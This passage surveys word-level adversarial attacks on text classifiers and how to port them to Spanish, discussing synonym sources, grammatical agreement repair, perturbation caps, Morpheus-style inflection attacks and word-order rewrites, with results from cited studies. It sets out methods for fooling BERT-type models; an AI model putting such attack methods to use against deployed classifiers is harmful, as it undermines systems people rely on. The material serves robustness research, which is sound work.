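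Arabic, which also has gender agreement, has the same problem. In *Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2024) took 50 candidates for each important word from an Arabic masked model, then applied a part-of-speech filter and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.80. Four native speakers rated 150 of the altered hotel reviews. Depending on the victim model, the average grammar score was 94.5% to 98% of the originals' score, and similarity of meaning averaged 86.5% to 88.5% of the maximum.

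Some replacements change the meaning in ways that matter for the label, which these averages don't show. In one review, the attack replaced "good" with "excellent", and the classifier changed its answer from Good to Excellent. Since the labels ran from Poor to Excellent, the new answer was arguably correct. In a social media post, "May God have mercy on Nadine" became "May God protect Nadine", which turned what reads like condolences into a wish for her safety. Alshahrani and colleagues present both as successful attacks.

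A Spanish version with the same filters could make the same mistakes. Changing "buena" to "excelente" would be harmless if the only labels were positive and negative, but wrong if the task were to predict a star rating. The filter therefore has to suit the task as well as the language.

Subword tokens cause a different problem. A masked model fills each gap with one token, so it can't fill a single gap with a word that the tokenizer splits. If an attack hides one token in "Compré dos ___" ("I bought two ___"), BETO can propose "naranja" ("orange"), which is ungrammatical after "dos", but not "naranjas", which its tokenizer splits in two. For the same reason, it can't propose many other Spanish plurals and verb forms.

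An attack can open several gaps instead, but with 50 candidates per gap, a two-token word has 2,500 possible combinations and a three-token word has 125,000. Most of these aren't words, so the attack needs a Spanish word list or some other check to discard them. It takes less computation to propose lemmas, which are more likely to be single tokens, and inflect them afterwards, but this loses part of the advantage of using the sentence to choose replacements.

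Switching an existing attack from vectors to a masked model is fairly easy. TextAttack's A2T recipe can take its English candidates from either counter-fitted vectors or BERT. Someone adapting it to Spanish could use BETO instead of building counter-fitted vectors for the candidates. They would still have to replace the recipe's part-of-speech check, sentence comparison and limit on the distance between word vectors.

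### Generative language models

A generative model can be given an instruction along with the sentence, such as to return a synonym for "coche" that suits a Mexican reader and is in the grammatical form the sentence requires. The other sources of replacement words cannot take such instructions. Two research groups in Spain published attacks of this kind in 2025, but neither provides evidence about Spanish text.

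Moreno-Muñoz, Ureña-López and Martínez-Cámara (2025) of the University of Jaén tested their attack only on English in *Subtle Shifts, Significant Threats*. They first used tools that estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's answer. They then gave each important word and its sentence to a small generative model and asked for one synonym. They compared six of these models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on four datasets.

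On short film reviews, the attack lowered BERT's F1 score, a measure of classification quality, from 83.9 to between 61.8 and 73.3, depending on the generative model. TextFooler was much more effective on similar reviews, reducing BERT's accuracy to 11.5%. The set-ups differ, but a likely reason is that TextFooler tests up to 50 replacements for a word, while the Jaén attack generates only one. A Spanish port could generate ten and test them all.

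A bad source of replacement words can make an attack look powerful. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues altered sentences from film reviews using synonyms from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which changed the classifier's answer for 17.3% of the texts. When they put random words in the same places, the figure rose to 63.5%. But the average similarity between original and altered texts fell from 0.80 to 0.31, so many of the altered texts had presumably lost their original meaning.

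The study's own combined score doesn't solve this. It multiplies the success rate by a factor that shrinks as the attack changes more words:

$$\text{score} = \text{success rate} \times \sigma\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\text{changed words in text } i}{\text{words in text } i}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which equals 0.5 at zero. If the attack changes every word, each logarithm is zero and the factor is 0.5. The penalty therefore removes at most half of the success rate, and it does not depend on what the new words mean. The random words scored 0.42 and the synonyms 0.11. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues report similarity separately, which is also necessary in a Spanish test.

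Some of the models' replies were unusable, even though the models were given the whole sentence. One reply replaced "dare" in "how dare you!" with a Chinese word, and others added extra words or rewrote part of the sentence. Even an example that the researchers present as a success has errors. It changes "a moving and not infrequently breathtaking film" to "an captivating and not occasionally stunning film", but the article is wrong and "not occasionally" doesn't mean "not infrequently".

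The prompt may contribute to this, since it requires the model to return the nearest word even when no suitable synonym exists. A Spanish prompt should let the model answer that there is none, and it should specify the regional variety. The software should reject replies that contain more than one word or aren't in Spanish.

Two of the three tools that the Jaén study used to pick important words, Captum and SHAP, can select a subword token, and the attack then replaces only that piece of the word. In Spanish, the attack could end up looking for a synonym of the final "s" in "naranjas". LIME is a sensible choice for a Spanish version because it always works with whole words and also had the highest average score in English (0.111, compared with 0.090 for Captum and 0.068 for SHAP).

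*Advancing text adversarial example generation using large language models* (Madrueño, Fernández-Isabel and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that first prompts a generative model to paraphrase the text. Further prompts then replace the words that most affect the prediction with synonyms or misspellings, or insert neutral words beside them. On one set of single-sentence reviews and one of full-length reviews, the method deceived the victim models 29% to 85% more than the best competing methods, while preserving the meaning about equally well.

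If those percentages are relative, the new method would fool a model on about 52 to 74 texts out of 100 where a competing attack fooled it on 40. The paper's abstract doesn't name the language of the reviews, so this result can't count as evidence about Spanish. The result also doesn't show how good the synonyms were, because paraphrases, misspellings and inserted words all contributed to the gain.

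*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) points out that replacing a single word often changes the meaning of the whole phrase. Its attack, also built for English, avoids this problem by having a generative model rephrase the text. Spanish idioms present the same problem. "Tomar el pelo" literally means "to take the hair" but is used to mean "to tease", and no synonym of "pelo" preserves that meaning.

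### Checking candidates before the attack

A tester can compare these sources on Spanish text without attacking any model. They can take 100 content words from the test set, each in its sentence, collect candidates from every source and ask Spanish speakers which ones keep the meaning. Two figures then summarise each source:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{words with at least one acceptable candidate}}{\text{words checked}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{acceptable candidates}}{\text{all candidates}}$$

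For "El coche es rojo", a strict judge in Madrid might accept only "automóvil" and "vehículo" from WordNet's list of eight words, a precision of 25%. A judge in Bogotá might also accept "carro" and "auto", which would raise precision to 50%. Low coverage tends to lower the attack success rate, and low precision tends to inflate it.

A tester can also use one source to correct another, for example by taking candidates from WordNet and using BETO to rank them by how well they fit the sentence. In "Aparqué el coche en el garaje" ("I parked the car in the garage"), this should put "vagón" ("railway carriage") at the bottom of the list. It would help less with "El coche es rojo" ("The car is red"), since a railway carriage can be red too. For sentences like that, the tester could ask a generative model whether the two versions mean the same, and have Spanish speakers check a sample of its answers.

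## Keeping a Spanish sentence grammatical after a replacement

A Spanish synonym may have the wrong ending or require other words in the sentence to change. TextFooler's part-of-speech filter catches neither problem. An attack can either reject replacements that don't fit the sentence or adjust the sentence to fit the replacement.

### What a part-of-speech filter lets through

Even in English, the filter lets wrong endings through. For *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) ran TextFooler's output through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. In 50% of cases, it found more errors in the altered text than in the original. In one of these, TextFooler had changed "a grating, emaciated flick" to "a grates, lanky flick".

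English gives an attack relatively few endings to get wrong. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (2020) notes that an English word usually has fewer than five inflected forms. A Spanish adjective can have four, and a Spanish verb has about fifty. Every replacement in this table has the same part of speech as the original word:

| Feature | Original | Passes the filter | Form needed |
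|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | La música es bonita ("The music is pretty") | La música es precioso | preciosa |
| Number | Los actores son malos ("The actors are bad") | Los actores son pésimo | pésimos |
| Person | Odié el final ("I hated the ending") | Detestó el final | detesté |
| Tense | La película ganó un premio ("The film won a prize") | La película obtiene un premio | obtuvo |
| Mood | No creo que funcione ("I don't think it works") | No creo que sirve | sirva |

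A Spanish reader would immediately notice the errors in gender, number and mood. The other two sentences are grammatical, but "Detestó el final" attributes the opinion to someone else, and "obtiene" puts the winning of the prize in the present.

The source of the candidates affects how often this happens. A masked language model predicts words that fit the sentence, which probably helped Alshahrani and colleagues keep their Arabic texts fairly grammatical with only a part-of-speech filter. Candidates from word vectors are found without using the rest of the sentence, so they need a stricter filter.

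Even people don't always keep a text grammatical when they replace words in it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), substitutions that people chose increased the number of grammatical errors in 34.7% of the English texts.

### Filtering by grammatical features

The simpler remedy is to compare grammatical features as well as parts of speech. For each feature $f$, such as gender or tense, let $r_f$ be the value that the sentence requires at that position. A candidate $c$ passes if it has the right part of speech and

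$$f(c) = r_f \quad \text{or} \quad f(c) \text{ is unmarked}$$

for every feature. "Mediocre", for example, is unmarked for gender.

The gender of a replacement has to be determined from the sentence, because the original word may not show it. In "La actuación es mediocre" ("The acting is mediocre"), only the noun and its article show that a replacement adjective must be feminine. A filter that only copied the features of "mediocre" would have no basis for choosing "mala" over "malo".

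Looking up a candidate's grammatical features in a dictionary of word forms is safer than running a tagger on the altered sentence. Taggers use context, so one might label "precioso" as feminine because a feminine adjective belongs there. Some forms have several readings, such as "esperaba", which can mean "I expected" or "he or she expected". The filter should accept such a form if any of its readings fits.

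This filter works with vectors and masked models, which return inflected words, but it works badly with a list of lemmas. Every adjective on such a list is singular, so if the original is the plural "aburridas", the filter will reject them all.

Filtering also discards good synonyms. "Película" can be replaced with "cinta", "filme", "film" or "largometraje" ("feature film"), but only "cinta" is also feminine. A more careful filter would require the same gender only when another word depends on it. In "Vi películas" ("I saw films"), no other word depends on the noun's gender, so "Vi largometrajes" should pass.

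### Repairing the sentence

The other remedy keeps synonyms such as "filme" and changes the words around them:

1. Parse the sentence to find each word's lemma and features, and the links between words.
2. Look up the lemma's synonyms and choose one.
3. Put the synonym into the form that the sentence requires. An adjective takes its gender and number from its noun, while a verb keeps the person, number, tense and mood of the original. A noun keeps its number but brings its own gender.
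4. If a noun has changed gender, correct every article, adjective, participle and pronoun that agrees with it.
5. Correct spellings that depend on the next word. For example, "de la película" becomes "del filme", and "lenta y aburrida" becomes "lenta e insípida" if "insípida" ("dull") replaces "aburrida".
6. Check the agreement again, and only then test the sentence on the model.

The attack must treat all these changes as one replacement. If it tested the sentence after changing only the noun, the model might give a wrong answer to the ungrammatical version, and the attack would stop there.

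Some constraints designed for English would also stop the attack from repairing agreement. A ban on changing stop words would prevent "la" from becoming "el". *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) also protects pronouns, because replacing them tends to cause grammatical errors, but in Spanish leaving a pronoun unchanged can cause an error too. If "filme" replaces "película" in "La película es lenta, pero la recomiendo" ("The film is slow, but I recommend it"), "la recomiendo" must become "lo recomiendo". The attack should protect these words from replacement by synonyms but allow them to change for agreement.

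*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar repair procedure, but uses it to balance mentions of men and women in training text. The program parses a sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must change, and reinflects them. For example, it turns "Los ingenieros son expertos" ("The male engineers are skilled") into "Las ingenieras son expertas".

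The inference step gives every possible set of grammatical tags a probability:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid S) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} k_i(t_i) \times \prod_{i \to j} a_{ij}(t_i, t_j)$$

Here $t_i$ is the tag of word $i$, such as "feminine plural", and $S$ is the parsed sentence with its parts of speech. The second product runs over every pair of linked words, such as an adjective and its noun. The factor $a_{ij}$ is high when the two tags agree as the words' parts of speech and the link between them require. The factor $k_i$ is greater than 1 if word $i$ keeps its original tag and equals 1 otherwise, which discourages unnecessary changes. An attack could require the new noun to be masculine and use the same formula to choose the other tags.

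Zmigrod and colleagues tested the procedure on 136 Spanish sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. Of their two versions, the one that found more of the necessary changes found 74% of them, and 93% of the changes it made were correct. A simple rule that linked only articles, similar words and adjectives to nouns found just 51% of the necessary changes, but 97% of the changes it made were correct. About 90% of the final word forms were correct. The component that inflects words was 97.8% accurate, so deciding which words to change was the harder part.

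If a program had an independent 74% chance of finding each change, it would correct all three words that depend on a noun only about 40% of the time. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for short reviews, since the test sentences averaged 37 words. The figures cover only the gender of nouns for people and the words that agree with them. The inflection component learned only from words marked for gender, so we can infer little from its accuracy about how it would handle verb tense and mood.

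### "Película" and the cap on changed words

Many attacks limit the share of words they may change. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018), for example, used limits of 20% and 50% in different experiments. In Spanish, such a cap can favour ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones:

| Sentence | Words changed | Perturbation rate | Grammatical? |
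|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is boring and slow → The film is boring and slow | 1 of 6 | 17% | Yes |
| La película es aburrida y lenta → La cinta es aburrida y lenta | 1 of 6 | 17% | Yes |
| La película es aburrida y lenta → La filme es aburrida y lenta | 1 of 6 | 17% | No |
| La película es aburrida y lenta → El filme es aburrido y lento | 4 of 6 | 67% | Yes |

Caps of 20% and 50% both allow the ungrammatical version with "filme" but block the repaired one. The English replacement passes easily. "Cinta" passes too, but it can also mean "tape" or "ribbon", and a classifier may handle it well but fail on "filme".

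Longer texts reduce the problem but don't remove it. A 20% cap on a 30-word review allows six changes. If the review includes this sentence and no other word depends on "película", replacing the noun uses four changes and leaves two for the rest of the review, whereas the English replacement would leave five.

A better cap for Spanish would count only the words the attack selected for replacement, excluding the changes that agreement then required. By that count, the repaired sentence has one replacement in six words. Results should still include the ordinary perturbation rate, because the model receives four new words regardless of why they changed. The program also has to align the two texts before counting. When "de la" becomes "del", every later word moves one place to the left, and a position-by-position comparison would count them all as changed.

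### Spanish tools and grammar checkers

Several free tools can do the analysis. Stanza, Trankit and spaCy label the parts of speech and features of Spanish words, find their lemmas and parse the sentence. FreeLing also has a large dictionary of Spanish word forms, which suits the feature filter. UniMorph, a collection of inflection tables for many languages, lets a program look up an irregular form such as "sirva" instead of predicting it.

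Published scores for Spanish taggers and parsers usually come from edited text, such as the newspaper articles in the AnCora corpus. Reviews and social media posts contain more slang, misspellings and missing accents, so the tools will probably make more mistakes on them. Checking the tools' output by hand on a few dozen of the texts to be attacked gives a more relevant estimate of their accuracy.

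LanguageTool has rules for Spanish and could check the finished sentence, but it misses many errors in English. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took 1,039 sentences in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence to a wrong form. LanguageTool then reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of altered English texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%.

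The same kind of test would be easy to run in Spanish. A tester could take 100 correct sentences, add one agreement error to each and count how many of the errors LanguageTool reports. The mismatched words should be adjacent in half of the sentences ("la filme") and further apart in the rest ("El filme que vimos ayer es aburrida", "The film we saw yesterday is boring"), since rules based on neighbouring words may miss the second kind.

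Similarity scores can't replace a grammar check. Chiang and Lee found that the word vectors used by TextFooler often place other forms of a word closer to it than its synonyms. Raising the similarity threshold therefore keeps wrongly inflected forms and discards synonyms. Spanish fastText vectors probably make this problem worse because they also reflect spelling. The attack should reject any candidate with the same lemma as the original word.

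Automatic fluency scores can also mislead. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* ran two English attacks on several languages, including Spanish, after removing their part-of-speech and stop-word constraints. One attack changed the French phrase "à peine mieux" ("barely better") to the ungrammatical "vraiment bon mieux" (roughly "really good better"). The altered sentence scored −4.89 for fluency, where higher is better, and passed the stricter threshold of −9. A grammatical paraphrase from the paper's own method scored lower, at −6.74.

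### Errors that agreement checks miss

Two verbs can mean nearly the same thing but need different sentence structures. In "Amo esta película" ("I love this film"), the speaker is the subject. "Gustar" ("to like") makes the film the subject, so "Me gusta esta película" is literally "This film pleases me". Replacing "amo" with the matching form of "gustar" gives "Gusto esta película", which has the right person, tense and mood but is not how a Spanish speaker would say it. "Adoro" ("I adore") can replace "amo" without any other change.

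Other verbs need a preposition or an extra pronoun. "Recuerdo el final" and "Me acuerdo del final" both mean "I remember the ending". An attack that changes only the verb in the first sentence produces "Acuerdo el final", which means something like "I agree on the ending". English has similar problems. *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres* (2021), which applied TextFooler to English and Russian, points out that replacing "should" with "need" requires changes to the rest of the sentence.

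The safest solution is to accept a replacement verb only if it takes the same kind of subject, object and preposition as the original. AnCora-Verb, a lexicon of Spanish verbs, lists this information. A tester without such a lexicon could search a parsed corpus for the replacement verb used in the same pattern, although a rare verb might not appear often enough to show whether it fits.

"Ser" and "estar" both mean "to be", but they are rarely interchangeable. "El público está aburrido" means that the audience is bored, while "El público es aburrido" means that it is boring. An attack that treats both verbs as stop words won't swap them, but it can still choose the wrong adjective. "Listo" means "ready" with "estar" and "clever" with "ser", so a synonym list may offer "inteligente" for both. Changing "El actor está listo" to "El actor está inteligente" keeps the agreement, but the new sentence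 is odd and no longer says that the actor is ready.

Feminine nouns that begin with a stressed "a" sound usually take "el" in the singular, but their adjectives stay feminine, as in "el agua fría" ("the cold water"). A check that treats "el" as proof of a masculine noun would reject this phrase, and a repair tool might change it to the incorrect "el agua frío". The article becomes "la" again when an adjective separates it from the noun, as in "la fría agua". Zmigrod and colleagues' formula uses tags and sentence structure but not the words themselves, so it can't account for this exception. A repair program needs a list of these nouns.

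Nouns with one form for both genders cause a different difficulty. "Intérprete" ("performer") can refer to a man or a woman, so "La actriz es fantástica" ("The actress is fantastic") can become "La intérprete es fantástica". If the program treats "intérprete" as masculine by default, it will produce "El intérprete es fantástico", which refers to a man. "Estrella" ("star"), however, is always feminine, so "El actor está cansado" ("The actor is tired") becomes "La estrella está cansada" even though the person is still a man.

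### Whether grammatical checks lower the success rate

Enforcing grammar should make fewer attacks succeed, for two reasons. The attack has fewer replacements to choose from, and it loses those that work because their grammatical errors make the text unlike the model's training data. Comparing an attack with and without a grammar check isn't enough to separate these effects, since both would lower the success rate.

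The best-known experiment is in English. Morris and colleagues built a stricter TextFooler with three main changes. They raised the required similarity to 0.9 between word vectors and 0.98 between sentence vectors, and they used LanguageTool to reject replacements that introduced errors. They then removed each check in turn. The table gives attack success rates against BERT:

| English task | Original TextFooler | All strict checks | Without LanguageTool | Without the word-vector check |
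|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 52.9% |
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 74.6% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 69.8% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

The stricter attack succeeded far less often, but the grammar checker accounted for little of the difference. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by 0.5 to 1.8 percentage points, while removing the word-vector check raised it by 42 to 73 points.

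LanguageTool had little effect partly because the similarity checks had already rejected most replacements, leaving few for it to check. Chiang and Lee later showed that it also missed many wrong verb forms; the stricter attack's replacements were often just ungrammatical forms of the original verbs. A Spanish check that reliably enforced gender, number, person, tense and mood would reject many more candidates, so it could have a much larger effect.

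Some evidence suggests that errors help an attack. *It's Morphin' Time!* describes an English attack that can make models fail by changing only the inflection of words. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, even a grammatical change of ending, from "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", made BERT label a negative review as positive. Neither result shows how much of a synonym attack's success comes from errors.

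Repairing the grammar could even increase the attack's success rate. Replacing "película" with "filme" changes one word, but the repair brings the total to four, which gives the model more unfamiliar text. A strict cap on changed words would block the repaired sentence and hide this effect.

No published experiment seems to vary grammatical constraints in Spanish. One could separate the two explanations by running the same attack three times: with all candidates, with only those that pass the feature filter, and with a random selection of the same size as the filtered set. Suppose the success rates were 60%, 42% and 50%, respectively. The drop from 60% to 50% would come from having fewer choices, and the further drop to 42% from excluding ungrammatical candidates. The random selection should be repeated several times, since a single draw might keep or lose the most effective words by chance.

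Another test takes less work and starts from ungrammatical texts that have already succeeded as attacks. If "La filme es aburrida y lenta" makes the classifier give a wrong answer, the tester can correct the sentence to "El filme es aburrido y lento" and run the classifier again. If the answer is now right, that suggests the attack depended on the grammatical error. If it is still wrong, the new noun may be responsible, but so may the changes to the article and the two adjectives. Testing "El película es aburrido y lento", which makes those three changes but keeps the original noun, would help show which is responsible.

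## Attacks that change inflection or sentence structure

An attack can also change a word's ending or reorder the words instead of using synonyms. Spanish has many more endings than English, but most of the extra ones change the meaning. Spanish also has a freer word order, which gives an attacker several ways to rearrange a sentence without changing its meaning, though there are fewer possible reorderings than endings.

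### Morpheus

Morpheus, an English attack from 2020, works only on endings. *It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* introduced it to show how badly models handle the English of dialect and second-language speakers. The attack replaces nouns, verbs and adjectives with whichever of their own forms harm the prediction most. Its aim is to find

$$x' = \arg\max_{x_c} \mathcal{L}(y, f(x_c))$$

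where $f$ is the victim model, $y$ is the correct answer, $x_c$ is a version of the text with different endings, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is larger the further the model's output is from $y$.

Testing every combination of endings would take too long, so Morpheus handles one word at a time:

1. A tagger finds the first noun, verb or adjective.
2. The software library lemminflect reduces the word to its lemma and lists its other forms. The attack keeps only forms with the same part of speech, so the noun "duck" can become "ducks" but not "ducked".
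3. The model scores each version, and the attack keeps the form that raises the loss most. If no form raises it, the word stays as it was.
4. The attack moves on to the next word, with the earlier changes still in place, and stops as soon as the model's answer is completely wrong.
5. If it reaches the end without success, it goes through the text again from the last word to the first.

For example, Morpheus changed "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?" The model's output changed from the correct answer, 2018, to a prediction that the question had no answer.

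The main experiments tested English-to-French translation and question answering on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In the table, the question-answering scores are F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer, and the translation score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

| Model | Original text | Random endings | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
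| BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
| SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Transformer-big, English to French | 43.2 | 30.4 | 20.6 |

All three question-answering models were tested on the same answerable questions. SQuAD 2.0 also contains unanswerable ones, and models trained on it tended to reply "no answer" when the endings were wrong. The random column is a baseline for measuring the effect of the search. Random endings lowered the second BERT model's score by 7 points, while the endings that Morpheus chose lowered it by 24. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

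Few of the altered questions were grammatical enough to count as valid adversarial examples. Native speakers of American English thought only 12% of them could have come from a native speaker. They attributed 43% to an experienced second-language speaker, 32% to a beginner and 14% to no human at all. But in 84% of their ratings, they judged the altered question at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the original.

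The researchers trained SpanBERT once more on text with randomly changed word endings, favouring the kinds of ending that Morpheus had used most. This raised its score under a fresh attack from 69.5 to 82.8 but lowered its score on unaltered questions from 88.5 to 86.8.

*Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) proposed a different defence. It splits each inflected English word into its base form and a symbol for its grammar, so a wrong ending changes the symbol but not the base. In a Spanish version, the model could not safely learn to ignore those symbols. In "Hablo español" ("I speak Spanish"), for example, only the symbol for the verb ending would show who speaks.

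More recent work tests prompted models instead of small question-answering models. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tested six large language models with seven patterns of user error in English prompts. The errors made the models worse at following instructions but did little harm to the translations. If a prompted Spanish classifier behaves similarly, bad grammar may lead to replies with no usable label more often than to wrong labels, so a tester should count the two separately.

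No Spanish run of Morpheus was found, although one may exist. TextAttack includes a Morpheus recipe, but its goal is to lower the BLEU score of a translation, so attacking a classifier requires a different goal. The recipe also gets its word forms from lemminflect, which supports only English. A Spanish version could use the Spanish tables in UniMorph instead.

### Counting the forms

An attack that changes inflection could try more versions of a sentence in Spanish than in English. "Recomiendo películas cortas" ("I recommend short films") has one verb, one noun and one adjective. The verb alone, "recomendar", has 51 different one-word forms in the Real Academia Española's conjugation tables, not counting the "vos" forms used in Argentina and elsewhere.

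| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | 4 (recommend, recommends, recommended, recommending) | 51 |
| Noun | 2 (film, films) | 2 (película, películas) |
| Adjective | 3 (short, shorter, shortest) | 4 (corto, corta, cortos, cortas) |
| Possible combinations | 24 | 408 |
| Altered versions tested in one pass | 6 | 54 |

The number of combinations is the product of the three counts. Morpheus tests far fewer because it changes one word at a time. If word $i$ has $k_i$ forms, one pass tests at most

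$$\sum_i (k_i - 1)$$

altered versions. The Spanish phrase therefore has 17 times as many combinations as the English one but needs only 9 times as many queries. That is still a real cost. *It's Morphin' Time!* dismisses the cost of queries because English words have so few forms, and the same argument doesn't hold for Spanish verbs.

The verb accounts for nearly all of the difference. Without it, English has six combinations and Spanish has eight.

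Most of the extra verb forms are useless to an attacker because they change the meaning of the sentence. As with "recomiendo" and "recomienda", changing "Hablo español" to "Habla español" produces a grammatical sentence about someone else. None of the other 50 forms of "recomendar" means that the writer now recommends short films. Some change the person or the time, and others don't form a statement at all. If a classifier's answer then changes, the new answer may be correct.

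An attack that changes Spanish word endings could have a very high success rate but produce hardly any adversarial examples, because its edits can also change the meaning of the text. If it excluded every edit that changed the meaning, it might not have many more edits available than an English attack.

Research on other languages also suggests that more inflection doesn't necessarily make a model weaker. All the attacks in *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* performed poorly on Arabic, which is highly inflected. The paper gives inflection as one possible reason, but the attacks also relied on language models trained on relatively little Arabic. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested how well models form the plurals of invented words in Spanish, English, Catalan and Greek. Grammatical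 complexity predicted their accuracy less well than community size did. The models rarely made mistakes in Spanish, where one task was to turn "zoche" into "zoches".

### Wrong endings that leave the meaning clear

Some Spanish endings repeat information that another word already provides. Getting one of these wrong produces an agreement error, but the reader can still recover the meaning. Other endings are the only source of the information:

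| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gender of an adjective | La trama es lenta → La trama es lento ("The plot is slow") | Error, same meaning |
| Number of a verb with a subject | Los actores convencen → Los actores convence ("The actors are convincing") | Error, same meaning |
| Person of a verb with a subject | Yo hablo español → Yo habla español ("I speak Spanish") | Error, same meaning |
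| Person of a verb without a subject | Hablo español → Habla español | Correct, different speaker |
| Tense | Me gusta el cine → Me gustaba el cine ("I like cinema" → "I used to like cinema") | Correct, different time |
| Mood after "espero que" | Espero que gane → Espero que gana ("I hope it wins") | Error, same meaning |
| Mood after "aunque" | Aunque sea lenta, la veré → Aunque es lenta, la veré ("Even if it's slow, I'll watch it" → "Although it's slow, I'll watch it") | Correct, now says that the film is slow |

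A port of Morpheus could allow a wrong ending only if another word still shows the information that the correct ending gave. "Yo habla español" would pass because of "yo", but "Habla español" would not. The check should compare each new version with the original text, as TextFooler's similarity check does, rather than with the previous version. Otherwise, the attack could change "Los actores convencen" to "Los actores convence", then to "Los actor convence" and finally, if it may also change articles, to "El actor convence", which is grammatical but is about one actor instead of several.

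Whether a change of meaning matters also depends on the task. A news classifier should give "Habla español" the same topic as "Hablo español", but a sentiment classifier has good reason to treat "Odio esta película" ("I hate this film") differently from "Odia esta película" ("He or she hates this film").

Agreement errors make poor adversarial examples if the text is meant to look unaltered. They are more useful for testing whether a system works for people learning Spanish, but such tests should use errors that learners actually make. *It's Morphin' Time!* acknowledges that Morpheus does not meet this requirement, because it selects the errors that harm the model most. In English, almost half of the altered sentences that people found implausible involved changing "is" or "are" to "am" or "been".

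A corpus of learners' writing could show which Spanish errors are common. *Inflection of gender in Spanish as a foreign language* (Palacios Martínez and Fernández-Dobao, 2024) uses such a corpus to study gender. Learners write phrases such as "la problema" instead of "el problema" ("the problem"), so a realistic attack would also have to change articles, which Morpheus doesn't do. Here too, some changes affect the meaning. For example, "el cura" means "the priest", while "la cura" means "the cure".

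### Changing the structure of a sentence

English attacks on sentence structure often generate a whole new paraphrase. Spanish also allows several small, regular rewrites that English mostly doesn't. Each of them keeps the meaning in some sentences and fails in others:

| Rewrite | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Add or drop the subject | Recomiendo la película → Yo recomiendo la película ("I recommend the film") | Ella dirige bien → Dirige bien ("She directs well" → "He or she directs well") |
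| Move the subject after the verb | La película ganó el premio → Ganó el premio la película ("The film won the prize") | La novela copia la película → Copia la película la novela ("The novel copies the film" → either could be the copy) |
| Move an object pronoun | Quiero verlo → Lo quiero ver ("I want to see it") | Hay que verlo → Lo hay que ver ("You have to see it" → not standard Spanish) |
| Use a passive with "se" | La película fue rodada en Chile → La película se rodó en Chile ("The film was shot in Chile") | El actor fue criticado → El actor se criticó ("The actor was criticised" → "The actor criticised himself") |
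| Move a negative word | Nadie la recomienda → No la recomienda nadie ("Nobody recommends it") | Nadie la recomienda → La recomienda nadie (ungrammatical without "no") |

An attack can drop the subject of "recomiendo" ("I recommend") without making the sentence ambiguous, but not the subject of "recomendaba", which can mean that I, he or she used to recommend something. Adding "yo" doesn't change the facts but can add a contrast, since "Yo la recomiendo" may suggest that other people don't. Spanish subject pronouns also rarely refer to things, so "Es lenta" ("It's slow") can describe a film, but "Ella es lenta" sounds like a comment about a woman.

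Moving the subject to the end emphasises it. The sentence stays clear if the verb's number or common sense shows which noun is the subject. Spanish also normally puts "a" before an object that is a person, so "Criticó al actor el director" still means that the director criticised the actor.

Moving an object pronoun is the safest of these rewrites, because "quiero verlo" and "lo quiero ver" both mean "I want to see it". It works with verbs such as "querer" ("to want") and "poder" ("to be able to"), but not with every verb that takes an infinitive. "Insisto en verlo" ("I insist on seeing it") can't become "Lo insisto en ver". If there are two pronouns, both have to move, and the spelling may change. For example, "Quiero contártelo" ("I want to tell you about it") becomes "Te lo quiero contar", where "contar" has no accent.

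This rewrite can also create misleading word sequences. "No quiero verla" ("I don't want to see it") becomes "No la quiero ver", which contains "la quiero", a phrase that can mean "I love her" on its own. A simple classifier that relies on pairs of neighbouring words might score the second sentence as more positive, although both mean the same to a Spanish speaker.

The passive with "se" works best when the original doesn't say who performed the action. "La película fue rodada por Almodóvar" ("The film was shot by Almodóvar") has no natural equivalent with "se" that keeps the director's name. A program could turn the active sentence "El estudio canceló la serie" ("The studio cancelled the series") into "Se canceló la serie", which has the same topic but leaves out the studio, so it no longer answers the question "Who cancelled the series?"

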